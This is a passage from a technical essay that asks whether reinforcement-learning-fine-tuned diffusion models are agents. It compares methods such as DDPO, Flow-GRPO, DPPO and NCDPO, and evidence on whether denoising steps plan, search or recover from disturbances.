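They also found that the reward collapsed almost immediately if they removed the v⁻ term, so that the network learned only from good images. This may help explain why Black and colleagues found that DDPO did better than reward-weighted regression (RWR), which treats the finished image as a single action, and why Liu and colleagues later found the same for Flow-GRPO. RWR gives every image a weight of zero or more, so it never pushes the network away from bad images. AWM and DiffusionNFT do push it away from them, and both did better than Flow-GRPO on GenEval.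 So ignoring the individual steps was probably not RWR's weakness.

| Method | What counts as an action | Actions per image in training | Does the sampler need to add noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | The next, slightly cleaner image | 10 | Yes, at every step |
| MixGRPO | The next image, inside the window only | 4 of 25 steps | Yes, inside the window |
| Finite Difference Flow Optimization | The whole sampling process | 1 | Yes, a little, in at least one image of each pair |
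| AWM | The finished image | 1 | No |
| DiffusionNFT | Nothing needs to | None needed | No |

We shouldn't conclude that fewer actions are always better, because each team's method tends to win in that team's own tests. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, their four-action method, MixGRPO, clearly beat DiffusionNFT on one measure of human preference, and the two methods scored nearly the same on two others.

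### The argument from alternative formulations

The number of actions per image depends on how the training team chooses to describe the denoising process. DDPO's description gives 50, but another team could use the same starting weights, prompts and reward and train with ten actions, or four, or one. The number is therefore a property of the training setup and not of the model, so it can't show that a diffusion model is an agent.

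Some software lets users choose whether to treat the steps as actions. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch between Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM by changing one argument in a configuration file. In tests on FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward, the reward rose steadily with all three.

Flow-GRPO illustrates the argument even without comparison to another method. Its network trains on episodes of ten actions and then makes images in 40 steps. The weights don't determine whether the finished model makes ten decisions per image or 40, because the network only predicts a velocity from a noisy image and a time, however many times the sampler calls it.

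The methods also look more alike in their mathematics than in their descriptions. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) rewrite the gradients of Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT in a common form with two parts. One part, which is zero in some of the methods, keeps the network's prediction near a reference, such as the older network's prediction. The other pushes the prediction toward or away from a sample, depending on the reward. The sample is the finished image in AWM and DiffusionNFT, and the next noisy image in the chain in Flow-GRPO. In these gradients, then, the choice of what to treat as an action is largely a choice of which image to push the prediction toward or away from.

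This argument counts against one kind of evidence for agency. It gives no reason to think that the model isn't an agent, and a model might have agent-like properties that don't depend on how we count its actions.

One reply is that the choice of formulation might change the network. If training with many actions produced a different kind of model from training with one, we could learn something about the model from the number of actions, because that number would have helped shape it.

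The resulting networks do seem to differ. McAllister and colleagues compared images from Flow-GRPO and their own method at similar levels of reward, and the Flow-GRPO images had drifted further in style. After long training, Flow-GRPO also produced intermittent grid-like patterns, which they never saw with their own method. They had turned off the KL penalty for these tests, so the differences may be smaller in normal use. They attribute the drift to noisy updates, which change the network in many ways that don't affect the reward.

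Even the amount of noise in the training sampler can affect how the fine-tuned model scores. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DDPO at three noise levels and then ran each model with a deterministic sampler. The ImageReward scores were 0.84 at the standard level, 0.92 at 1.2 times that level and 0.77 at 1.5 times. Before fine-tuning, all these samplers should in theory produce the same distribution of finished images. Fine-tuning can make the distributions differ, because the reward depends only on finished images from the training sampler and doesn't directly constrain the steps in between.

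But differences in style, artifacts and scores aren't differences in agency. The case for agency would require evidence that training with more actions makes a network more agent-like, for example by making its early steps do more to prepare for later ones. None of these studies looked for that. McAllister and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by training the same starting network on the same rewards in both ways, but they compared the images, not what happens inside the networks. Ping and colleagues compared reward curves and sample images.

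A fairly simple experiment is still missing. A researcher could train one copy of a model with Flow-GRPO and another with AWM until both reached the same reward, then test how well each copy's internal activity at an early step predicts the contents of its finished image. If the predictions were much better for the Flow-GRPO copy, the number of actions would matter more than argued here.

There are reasons to expect only a small difference. Xue and colleagues' proof implies that the two kinds of training push the network in the same average direction at each step, up to a factor. Flow-GRPO also gives every step in a run the same credit, based on the finished image, so it doesn't specially reward an early step for setting up a later one. But the proof covers a single update under ideal conditions, and real training involves thousands of updates with as few as ten coarse steps per run, so small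 differences could add up.

A second reply is that a description can be optional and still be true. We can describe a player's game of chess as a series of 40 moves or, as game theorists sometimes do, as a single choice of a complete strategy that specifies a response to every possible position. The second description doesn't make the first false, and the player really is making moves. Similarly, being able to describe image generation as one action doesn't show that the individual steps aren't decisions.

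This reply is correct but incomplete. We believe a chess player makes decisions because the player can't be sure what the opponent will do, sees the opponent's move, and thinks again, not because someone wrote the game down as a list of moves. Those facts hold however the game is described. To show that denoising steps are decisions, we would need similar facts about what happens between one step and the next, and calling the steps "actions" doesn't supply them. In MixGRPO, the network does the same kind of calculation whether a step falls inside the window and counts as an action or falls outside it and doesn't.

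A noisy sampler adds the output of a random number generator between steps, and the network's next prediction depends on it, whereas a deterministic sampler adds nothing new. That dependence is a better starting point for arguing that the steps are real decisions than the number of actions in the training setup.

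## Does the denoising process have an environment, persistence or consequences?

People who doubt that the denoiser is an agent say it lacks an environment, persistence and consequences. We can check whether denoising steps are really actions by looking for these three things, none of which depends on how many steps a training team decides to call actions.

### What could the environment be?

The grid robot's commands can fail. If it tries to move up at the top wall, or if its wheels slip, it stays where it is. In DDPO every action succeeds, because the transition rule copies the action into the next state. The rule would even allow a jump from pure noise to a finished photograph in one step. The policy, which is the bell curve that the sampler draws from, keeps the steps small.

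The transition rule therefore adds nothing to what the policy already determines. But the sampler's noise, the prompt and the reward come from outside the network.

The noise is the most interesting of these because the network has to respond to it. The sampler moves the image away from the predicted centre, μ, by a random amount, and the next prediction has to start from the resulting image. If the network worked from μ instead, the new noise would remain in the finished picture. This is quite like the slipping wheels, which also interfere at random and which the robot can respond to only afterwards.

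However, the network can't control how much noise is added, because the sampler's settings fix σ_t for every step before the chain begins. A robot can learn to go around an icy patch on the floor, but the network can't steer toward images that receive less noise, because σ_t at a given step is the same for every half-finished image. Users can also set σ_t to zero. If the noise were the model's environment, this would remove it, yet the model would still make pictures much as before.

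Prompts also come from outside. Black and colleagues drew theirs at random, using a list of 398 animals in the file-size experiments. But a prompt stays the same throughout the chain, whatever the network does, so it only provides context, like the web page in the advertising example.

The reward model does respond to the picture. In one of Black and colleagues' experiments, a vision-language model called LLaVA wrote a short description of each finished image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The denoiser doesn't determine what LLaVA writes, so the response comes from outside, but it comes after the chain has ended. The score goes to the training algorithm, and the denoiser has no input that could receive it.

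| | Does it depend on what the network has done? | Does it reach the network before a later step in the same episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler noise | No | Yes |
| Prompt | No | Yes, from the start |
| Reward model's score | Yes | No |
| For comparison: the grid robot's walls | Yes, they block some moves and allow others | Yes, the robot detects that it hasn't moved |

The walls do both things, but each candidate in image generation does only one. Combining the candidates doesn't help, because a picture's score doesn't affect the noise or prompt that comes next.

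### What lasts from one image to the next?

During a chain, the half-finished image serves as a kind of memory. The network doesn't store its earlier predictions, so its only inputs at each step are the image, the prompt and the step number. If one step produces a rough outline of a horse, the next can build on it.

This memory lasts only as long as it takes to generate one image, which Black and colleagues report was about four seconds on one high-end graphics chip. The next chain starts from new noise and usually a new prompt, and nothing from the last image carries over.

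To distinguish agents from ordinary software, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, require, among other conditions, that an agent act over time. They say payroll software fails this condition because it "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." An image generator works the same way. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, similarly requires an agent to maintain some representation of its environment that persists between interactions, which rules out a model that processes each input independently.

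Some things last from image to image during training. Black and colleagues kept a running average of the rewards for each prompt, along with their spread, to judge whether a new image was better or worse than usual for that prompt. The training algorithm uses these figures to scale the weight updates, but the network never receives them. The weights also carry over, which raises the separate question of whether the agent might be the training process instead of the model.

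The lack of persistence is fairly weak evidence against agency on its own. A chess program that clears its memory after every game still has to respond to an opponent during the game. It matters more whether the model has to respond to anything like an opponent during those four seconds of denoising.

### Do the model's outputs affect its later inputs?

Franklin and Graesser also require that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails this requirement too, since its output doesn't normally change its later input. If we treat each whole image as one action, a diffusion model also fails, because the image doesn't affect the next prompt. This holds during DDPO's training as well, where the algorithm draws the next prompts without regard to the images the model has just made.

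At the level of single steps, though, the denoiser passes easily, because each step's output is the next step's input. An early step that puts the horizon too high changes every later input. This is true of both deterministic and noisy samplers.

But many programs pass the test in this way. Franklin and Graesser warn that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, every program is an agent. For example, a routine for finding the square root of 2 starts with a guess, g, and repeatedly replaces it with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, it produces 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each output is the next input, and a different early guess would change all the later ones, but the routine isn't acting on its surroundings. A deterministic sampler works the same way, with a far more complicated rule for calculating the next value. The complexity might matter to agency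 for other reasons, but feeding outputs back in as inputs isn't enough.

In training, one image can affect later images by changing the weights. Before fine-tuning, Black and colleagues' model never produced a picture of a dolphin riding a bike. They point out that training on this prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, since there would have been no successes to reward. The dolphin pictures improved because the model was also trained on prompts with other animals and activities, and all the prompts share the same weights. Pictures of other animals therefore affected later pictures of dolphins, but only because a training algorithm scored the images and adjusted the weights. Once training ends, new images no longer have this effect.

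Someone who dislikes a generated picture may rewrite the prompt and try again, and a saved picture can outlast the program that made it. A saved picture might seem to meet Bent's requirement that an agent's actions alter its environment in a lasting way, but Bent also excludes systems that simply map an input to an output, as the basic image generator does. The generator keeps no trace of the earlier picture, so it processes the rewritten prompt exactly as it would if a stranger had typed it.

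### Is it really a bandit problem?

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes a related criticism of reinforcement learning for language models. Training methods such as GRPO treat each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes as an action. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue that two assumptions make this formulation a Markov decision process in little more than name. The first is that the state is just the prompt followed by all the tokens so far, which are the model's past actions. The second is that the reward, which arrives only when the answer is complete, counts equally toward every token.

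Under these assumptions, they say, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is a single choice, and writing the tokens is only how the model constructs it, so the model isn't acting in an environment that changes as it goes.

They support this by simplifying GRPO's objective. They drop the KL penalty and assume that clipping has no effect. Since every token in an answer has the same advantage, they can take the advantage outside the sum over tokens. The simplified objective raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones.

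For example, suppose the model writes ten answers to a math problem and two are correct. A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, so the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each incorrect answer has (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. GRPO therefore trains the model to make all the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and, less strongly, to make all the tokens in the other eight less likely.

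A simpler method can do much the same thing. The model writes some answers, a checker sorts them into correct and incorrect, and supervised training raises the likelihood of the correct answers and lowers that of the incorrect ones, with equal weights. Samineni and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the Qwen3-8B model, accuracy was 91.5% for the simpler method and 92.1% for GRPO. With a DeepSeek math model, it was 83.7% for the simpler method and 82.4% for GRPO.

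The results were less close elsewhere. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a small Qwen model reached 66% with the simpler method and 71% with GRPO. A Llama model trained on GSM8K and tested on a different set of math problems reached 49% with the simpler method and 34% with GRPO. The two methods are similar, but the results don't show that they are interchangeable.

Much of this criticism applies to DDPO. Its transitions are deterministic, its reward comes at the end, and every step in a chain gets the same credit. Xue and colleagues proved that an average DDPO update matches reward-weighted denoising training, up to a factor at each step. Their proof closely parallels the argument about GRPO.

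GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 400 tokens gets half the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 200. Samineni and colleagues think this is why incorrect answers grew longer during training, which other researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. In DDPO, the model can't reduce the penalty per step by making a chain longer, because every chain has the same number of steps.

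The claim about states also needs changing, because each denoising state replaces the one before it. A language model's state records every token in order, so the finished answer is a complete list of the model's actions. The half-finished image at step 20, however, doesn't show what the image looked like at step 21, and many different routes could have led to it. Denoising is more like an ordinary MDP in this respect, since the grid robot's square doesn't record the robot's route either.

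Dividing the output into steps simplifies the mathematics more for a diffusion model than for a language model. The probability of a written answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is easy to calculate whether we treat the answer as one choice or as hundreds. Calculating the probability of an image would require adding up the probabilities of all the denoising paths that lead to it, and DDPO avoids this by using the probabilities of individual steps.

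The denoising process doesn't provide an environment. A language model's state contains the prompt and everything the model has written, while a denoising state contains the prompt, the step number and the model's latest output. In both cases, only random numbers enter from outside after the start. Samineni and colleagues' conclusion therefore also holds for denoising, and Black and colleagues had already described the one-choice version for images.

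### What the bandit argument leaves out

Describing denoising as a bandit problem doesn't rule out the denoiser being an agent, because a robot's task in a maze can be described the same way. Suppose the grid robot's wheels never slip. Exactly six routes reach the charger in four moves, and each has a return of 6. We could give the robot a list of routes, let it choose one, and then report the score, which would be a bandit problem. The robot would still have to move through the maze, and a route that ran into a wall would still fail.

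The wheels make a difference once they can slip. A robot that follows "right, right, up, up" without checking its position reaches the charger only if all four moves succeed, with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A robot that checks its position after every move always gets there eventually. We therefore can't replace the journey with a single choice of route without losing the robot's ability to correct for slips. The robot would have to choose a complete policy instead, with an instruction for every square.

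This suggests that we should test whether it helps to look at the situation partway through, rather than whether we can describe the task as a bandit problem. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise fix the whole chain in advance, so the half-finished image adds no information. With a noisy sampler it does, because the network needs to see where the noise has moved the image. By this test, a noisy denoising chain has slightly more in common with the slippery maze than with the dry one. But all the new information comes from a random number generator, and the chain has nothing like the maze's walls.

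It also doesn't matter that denoising happens entirely inside a computer. Franklin and Graesser's examples of agents include artificial-life programs, whose surroundings exist only on a screen or in memory. A simulated robot also acts only inside a computer, but when it tries to push a peg into a hole, the simulator calculates whether the peg fits, using rules that the policy didn't supply and can't override. Image generation has nothing like this calculation between denoising steps.

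### Robots that denoise their movements

Some robots use diffusion models as controllers. The mathematics is the same as for images, but the network turns random numbers into a short series of movements rather than an image. Instead of a prompt, it receives data on the robot's current situation, such as joint positions or camera images. The robot carries out the movements, observes the result and runs a new denoising chain.

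*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) extended DDPO's approach to these controllers by putting one MDP inside another. In the inner MDP, each denoising step is an action that produces a slightly cleaner set of movements, while the robot stays still. In the outer MDP, the robot carries out the finished movements and its surroundings change. A reward is possible only at this point. The controller then receives the new situation and fresh noise, and the next inner MDP begins.

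Image generation has no outer MDP, and Ren and colleagues describe text-to-image generation as a "non-interactive" use of diffusion models. In their notation, a denoising step does not change the robot's situation. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2026) discounts later rewards only when the robot's environment advances a step, so denoising steps take up no time in the outer MDP.

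DPPO achieved a success rate above 90% on Transport, a difficult simulated task that requires two robot arms. Ren and colleagues also used DPPO to train a controller in simulation to assemble a piece of furniture, then tried it on a real robot without further training. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. A controller that drew its movements from a single bell curve, with no denoising, succeeded in 88% of simulated attempts but none of the real ones. With an added penalty for departing from its original behavior, that controller succeeded in 50% of real attempts.

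The real robot also became better at correcting its mistakes. In one attempt before fine-tuning, it pushed a peg down without lining it up with the hole, then let go, and the peg fell over. In an attempt after fine-tuning, the peg was again misaligned at first, but the robot adjusted it until it went in and only then let go. These are individual examples, not a measured rate of correction, but they illustrate a response from the environment. The peg's position wasn't in the controller's output, so the robot had to observe it, and its next movements depended on what it observed.

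DPPO's method of estimating future rewards is also consistent with this. Like DPOK, DPPO uses a second network for the estimate. Ren and colleagues found that on hard tasks it was crucial to base the estimate only on the robot's situation and ignore the movements the denoiser had produced, so the useful forecasts were about the outer MDP. They suspect that ignoring the movements helps because they are so random.

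### Removing the inner decision process

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, kept the outer MDP and removed the inner one. They suspected that counting every denoising step as an action slowed learning by making episodes much longer. In their Transport experiments, an episode lasts up to 800 time steps and the robot carries out eight time steps of movement per observation, so it receives at most 100 observations. Their DPPO runs used 20 denoising steps for each set of movements, which gives the nested version up to 2,000 actions per episode.

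Their method, NCDPO, draws all the noise for a chain before denoising starts and treats it as part of the state. With the noise fixed, the denoising steps become one long deterministic calculation:

movements = f(situation, starting noise, noise for each step)

The network still runs once per denoising step, but only the finished movements count as an action. Policy gradients need a policy with some randomness, so the method adds a small amount of noise to the finished movements, which gives them a simple Gaussian likelihood. Training then differentiates back through all the denoising steps. Fan and colleagues had rejected a similar idea for Stable Diffusion because of its memory use and possible instability, but the networks here are far smaller. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, because training only differentiates the likelihood of the movements.

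Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated tasks. The walking and running scores in the table are scaled so that an ordinary network trained from scratch would score 100. The Square and Transport scores are success rates.

| Task | DPPO (nested MDPs) | NCDPO (outer MDP only) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98.4 | 126.4 |
| Walker2d | 101.2 | 118.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 82.3 | 122.0 |
| Square | 87.0% | 87.3% |
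| Transport | 91.3% | 96.7% |

NCDPO clearly did better at walking and running, but the results were close on the two tasks with robot arms. Removing the inner MDP may not explain the whole difference, because the settings Yang and colleagues list show that NCDPO also used a larger network and only five denoising steps. They ran all their tests in simulation, so there is no counterpart to the real furniture assembly. Still, the results show that a robot can learn these tasks when its denoising steps don't count as actions.

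The denoising steps do affect how well the robot performs. When Ren and colleagues disturbed the robot's movements during training, DPPO coped well as long as the controller used at least four denoising steps, while the controllers without denoising failed. But NCDPO runs denoising steps too and doesn't treat them as actions, so the benefit of having them doesn't require them to be decisions.

Researchers choose quite freely where to draw the boundary between the policy and the environment inside the denoising chain. Black and colleagues count the fresh noise at each step as part of the policy. Ren and colleagues count the starting noise of each new chain as part of the environment, and Yang and colleagues include all the noise in the state.

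In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) train robot controllers that follow written instructions. One version of their method selects a single denoising step at random as the action for each set of movements. Software that they call an "environment wrapper" carries out the other denoising steps and then moves the robot, so most of the network's own calculations count as part of its environment. Another version treats the complete denoising sequence as one action in an ordinary robot MDP. Chen and colleagues report large improvements from their approach.

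None of these choices affects the boundary between the robot and the objects around it. Researchers were still using nested MDPs in September 2026, when *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* described a controller that takes ten denoising steps to plan 50 movements. The robot carries out the first five movements before observing its surroundings again. We could count the ten denoising steps as ten actions, one action, or part of the environment, and the robot would still have to observe the effects of its five movements.

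If we remove the inner MDP from the Transport task, up to 100 rounds of moving and observing remain, and what the robot observes in each round depends on what it did before. If we remove it from an image generator, only one prompt, one picture and one score remain. The robot's environment and the consequences of its actions don't come from the denoising steps, so an image generator doesn't gain them by using the same mathematics.

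An image generator could have an outer MDP of its own. Ren and colleagues suggest applying their method to image generation over several turns, with a person giving feedback on each picture. If the model received the earlier pictures and comments with each new request, that history would persist from one picture to the next, and each picture would affect the next request. The person would then be the environment, and the denoising steps would not have to change.

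## Do early denoising steps plan for the finished image?

A system can plan without interacting with an environment. A chess player who works through a game in her head gets no replies from an opponent, but she still picks early moves for what they make possible later. If a denoiser's early steps did something similar, such as placing the horizon low because of how the finished picture would look, that would be better evidence of agency than the way denoising is written as a Markov decision process.

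### Every step contains a guess at the finished image

A flow model is trained on mixtures of a clean image and noise, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · (noise), to predict the velocity v = (noise) − x_0. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture leaves x_0, so at any denoising step, subtracting t times the predicted velocity from the current noisy image gives an estimate of the finished image. A diffusion model's noise prediction also gives such an estimate. Researchers can turn these estimates into viewable pictures. The early pictures are blurry, but they often show which objects will appear and where.

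The network doesn't need a goal to estimate the finished image accurately, even though an early estimate can look like a plan. The best estimate is the average of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, and training pushes the network toward that average regardless of what the images are for.

For example, suppose that an "image" is a single pixel, and that half the training images are black (−1) and half are white (+1). The best estimate is then

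estimate of x_0 = tanh( (1 − t) · x_t / t² )

At t = 1 the estimate is 0, a middle grey that blends black and white equally, whatever the noise. If x_t is 0.3 when t is 0.5, the estimate is 0.54, a light grey. If x_t is 0.7 when t is 0.2, the estimate is practically 1, which is white. By the end, the estimate is either black or white. With a deterministic sampler, starting noise above zero leads to white and starting noise below zero leads to black. Neither the model nor the sampler ever compares black with white to see which would be better.

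### The value of a half-finished image

To pick a layout for its effects, a system needs some measure of how good those effects are likely to be. Reinforcement learning has a standard one, called the value:

V(x_t, c) = the average of r(x_0, c), over the finished images x_0 that the chain may reach from x_t

The value can differ from the score of the estimated image. Suppose the reward for our pixel is 1 for pure black or pure white and 0 for anything in between. At the start, the estimate is grey, which scores 0, but the value is 1 because every possible ending scores 1.

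*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) compares three ways to approximate the value. Scoring the estimate takes little compute but can be badly off when there is a lot of noise, as with the pixel. Finishing the chain many times and averaging the scores is more accurate but takes much more compute. The third way is to train a network to predict the value directly. The paper's method joins the front part of a diffusion network to the back part of a reward model, then trains the combined network to predict a clean image's score from a noisy version of it. Building one such network took about ten hours on a single chip.

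Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, also learn the value explicitly. They train a network to predict the final reward from any half-finished image, then use its predictions to adjust the denoiser at every step. They contrast this with policy gradient methods such as DDPO, which use only the final reward. DDPO keeps a running average for each prompt, but that average is the same whether a half-finished image is promising or hopeless. Flow-GRPO's group average isn't a value estimate either, but the optional second network in DPOK is.

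*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between these that scores the estimates without learning a value. It scores the estimated image before and after each step and credits the step with the difference. If the scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the three steps get +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to the total improvement. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same credit.

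As with DPOK's forecast, the denoiser in these training methods makes its images without access to the value or score. People might mean three different things by "planning". A denoiser can predict the finished image. A chain can settle, meaning that it could have ended in several ways but from some step onward can end in only one. Or a denoiser can choose, meaning that it goes one way because of what that way leads to. Ordinary training produces prediction, and our pixel settles without anything more, so evidence of choice would have to show more than prediction and settling.

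### Layout first, details later

Image models settle at least the main contents of the picture early. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how well the estimated image matched the prompt at each step. In all three models tested, the match rose steeply during the first 10 to 20% of denoising and then levelled off.

*DifFRACT* (2026) suppressed the internal features associated with "cat" in a network that makes images in four steps. Suppressing them early removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, but suppressing them late at the same strength removed it from none of 36.

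*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner test that changed only the random noise, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a noisy ten-step sampler. Six copies of a denoising chain were identical up to a chosen step, got different noise at that step, and then got the same noise for the remaining steps, so any difference in the finished images came from that one step. The finished images differed in whether they matched the prompt far more often when the noise varied at one of the first two steps than at one of steps four to seven.

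An artist who sketches the composition before painting the eyelashes usually has a reason for doing it in that order. Denoising has the same order for a reason that involves no strategy. Savani and colleagues work it out by comparing the strength of the picture with the strength of the noise for patterns of different fineness, k:

signal-to-noise ratio = ((1 − t)/t)² / k^α

Natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes, which k^α expresses, while noise is equally strong at every scale. If α is 2, a pattern with k = 10 has a ratio of 0.01 halfway through the chain (t = 0.5), but a pattern with k = 1 has already passed that level by t = 0.9. The network can therefore estimate broad shapes before fine details.

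Researchers disagree about what this means for training. Savani and colleagues found that early steps bring the largest changes in the estimated image's score, and their method preserves that emphasis. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that early steps are too chaotic for the final reward to be very informative about them, and apply that reward only in the middle of the chain. Both could be right about the facts, since early steps can determine a lot about the image even if there is no reliable way to tell at that point which of them will turn out well.

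### Several routes at once

The most striking claims about planning come from video models. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied LTX2.3, Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, and versions fine-tuned on a dataset of visual reasoning tasks. They focused on the fine-tuned Wan2.2, whose tasks included solving a maze, making a winning move at tic-tac-toe, moving a plant to a shelf and rotating a shape.

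Wang and colleagues decoded the estimated video at each step. In a maze, the early estimates showed several routes at once, then all but one faded. In the plant task, four possible paths appeared, one for each level of the shelf. For a rotating shape, the estimate was a blur of many overlapping angles. The team inspected 200 examples by hand and found one of these patterns in 72%. In most of the rest, the task was simpler and the model went straight to a solution. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the same patterns in a model that makes still images.

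The researchers compare this to a search that explores many branches and prunes the bad ones. They also tested it by replacing the whole half-finished video with pure noise at a single step, and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less harm. The model was most sensitive around steps 20 to 30, and they interpret this as the point when the conclusion becomes fixed.

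These interventions show that the steps pass information forward, but not that they carry out a search. Replacing everything with noise late in the chain would damage the output of any generator that builds it gradually, because few steps remain to rebuild it. When only one frame is replaced, the model can still copy from the neighbouring frames.

The overlapping routes have a simpler explanation too. If two routes through a maze are equally likely, the average of the possible videos shows both of them faintly, just as our pixel starts out grey. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear structure, while these candidates are coherent and fit the task, and that the fine-tuned model shows more candidates than general video models do. But averaging would explain both observations, because the videos being averaged are themselves coherent solutions, and a model that has learned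 what solutions look like will have more of them to average.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested the averaging explanation on chess. The researchers fine-tuned an image model on pictures of chess puzzles, each paired with the same picture with the best move marked in color. After one denoising step, the output showed several moves at once, some more strongly than others. To see whether this was an average, the researchers measured the model's probability for each legal move by adding noise to a picture of the move and checking how well the model removed it. Across 1,000 puzzles, the strength of the marks on each square correlated with these probabilities at 0.95 for starting squares and 0.93 for destinations.

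The later steps made the answer worse. Reading the strongest marks after one step gave the right move in 62.5% of 10,000 puzzles, while running all 20 steps gave it in 56.0%. If the later steps were searching among the candidates, they should have improved the answer.

The full chain did worse because it picks a move roughly at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose three moves have accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Always taking the most likely move is right half the time, while drawing one at random is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. On the first 1,000 puzzles, random draws of this kind should have been right 55.6% of the time. The actual 20-step samples were right 57.1% of the time, so the chain was settling on a move without choosing it, or doing something very close to that.

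The model still needs the later steps to draw a route through a maze, because the average of two routes isn't a route. Chess is only one task, so some of Wang and colleagues' examples may involve more than averaging, but we can't conclude that from the pictures of overlapping routes alone.

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) found that routes settle sooner than Wang and colleagues' account suggests. They tested video models, without further training, on mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a frozen lake. On small mazes, the pattern of movement in Wan2.2's estimate was already 93% similar to the final pattern after 5 of 40 steps. Larger mazes took longer. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a route can dominate this similarity measure while fainter alternatives remain visible, and Wang and colleagues' test instead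 measures when damage does the most harm.

Some of the failures look more goal-directed than the successes. When a maze was too long for the elf to finish within one video, Wan2.2 sometimes moved the gift next to the elf or added a second elf near the gift. Newman and colleagues describe this as putting reaching the goal ahead of following the maze's rules. Prediction could also explain this, because the prompt describes an elf reaching a gift, and a video in which the gift moves fits that description better than one in which the elf runs out of time.

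In Newman and colleagues' work, a search program outside the network chooses between denoising chains by their expected effects. It starts many chains, scores each one's estimated route after a few steps, and finishes only the most promising. With the same amount of computing, this raised success on the smallest mazes from 86.8% to 98.7%. On some accounts of agency, acting for reasons requires looking ahead, comparing and selecting, as this program does. If the denoiser already did this internally, we might expect the search program to help less.

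### Adding a part that can backtrack

In *Think Before You Paint*, Skierś, Grzanka and colleagues (2026) gave a diffusion model an internal state to compute with, separate from the half-finished image. They added a small second network, the Thinker, which revises this state many times within each denoising step. It then passes a signal to the denoiser, called the Painter, which they had already trained and keep fixed.

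The model with the Thinker solved 71.2% of very hard, single-solution Sudoku puzzles drawn with handwritten digits, while an ordinary diffusion model solved 2.9%. Making the ordinary model larger or giving it more denoising steps never took it above 5%. The gain also depended on running the Thinker repeatedly. With a single pass, the same trained network solved almost nothing.

To see what the Thinker was doing, the researchers trained a probe, a simple decoder that reads the Thinker's internal state as a filled-in Sudoku grid, and counted broken rules after each revision. Early in denoising, in up to a fifth of samples, the Thinker passed through grids that broke more rules than the one it had started the step with. In some of these cases, it then reached a valid grid before anything entered the image.

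This goes beyond gradually sharpening one answer, and it resembles a person erasing part of a solution to try something else. But the grid can get worse before it gets better without the network foreseeing the improvement. Some routine numerical methods also pass through worse solutions on the way to better ones. The probe may also give wrong readings for states that don't correspond to any grid.

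The finding also concerns the Thinker, a component that image generators like Stable Diffusion don't have. The ordinary model's estimates started with about 27 broken rules and levelled off at about 10.6, while those of the model with the Thinker fell below 1.5. If ordinary denoising steps already amounted to deliberation, adding a separate component for it shouldn't have made so much difference.

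### Does a disturbed chain return to its course?

Recovery from a disturbance suggests a goal only when it involves finding a new way to the same end, as when a traveller takes another road because the first is blocked. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom, but that gives us no reason to think it has a goal.

Much of the recovery in denoising is passive, like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. *ReState* (2026) intervened once, early in denoising, in models that remove objects from pictures. When there were many denoising steps, the later steps largely absorbed the change, and its effect on the finished image was about a tenth of that in a fast four-step model. Newman and colleagues added noise back to half-finished videos and let the model continue. The new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25%, compared with 68% for videos that began from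 different noise.

This fits the finding that different noise at an early step can change the outcome. If our pixel starts at 1.5, a push of −0.2 leaves it on the white side, and it still ends up white. If it starts at 0.1, the same push sends it to black. A system aiming at white would correct for the push in the second case, but the chain doesn't.

Skierś and colleagues put mistakes into a solved Sudoku, added noise to return it to some point in the denoising chain, and let each model finish it. The ordinary diffusion model repaired more than 70% of single mistakes introduced halfway through the chain, but far fewer at other points, and it did badly when many digits were wrong.

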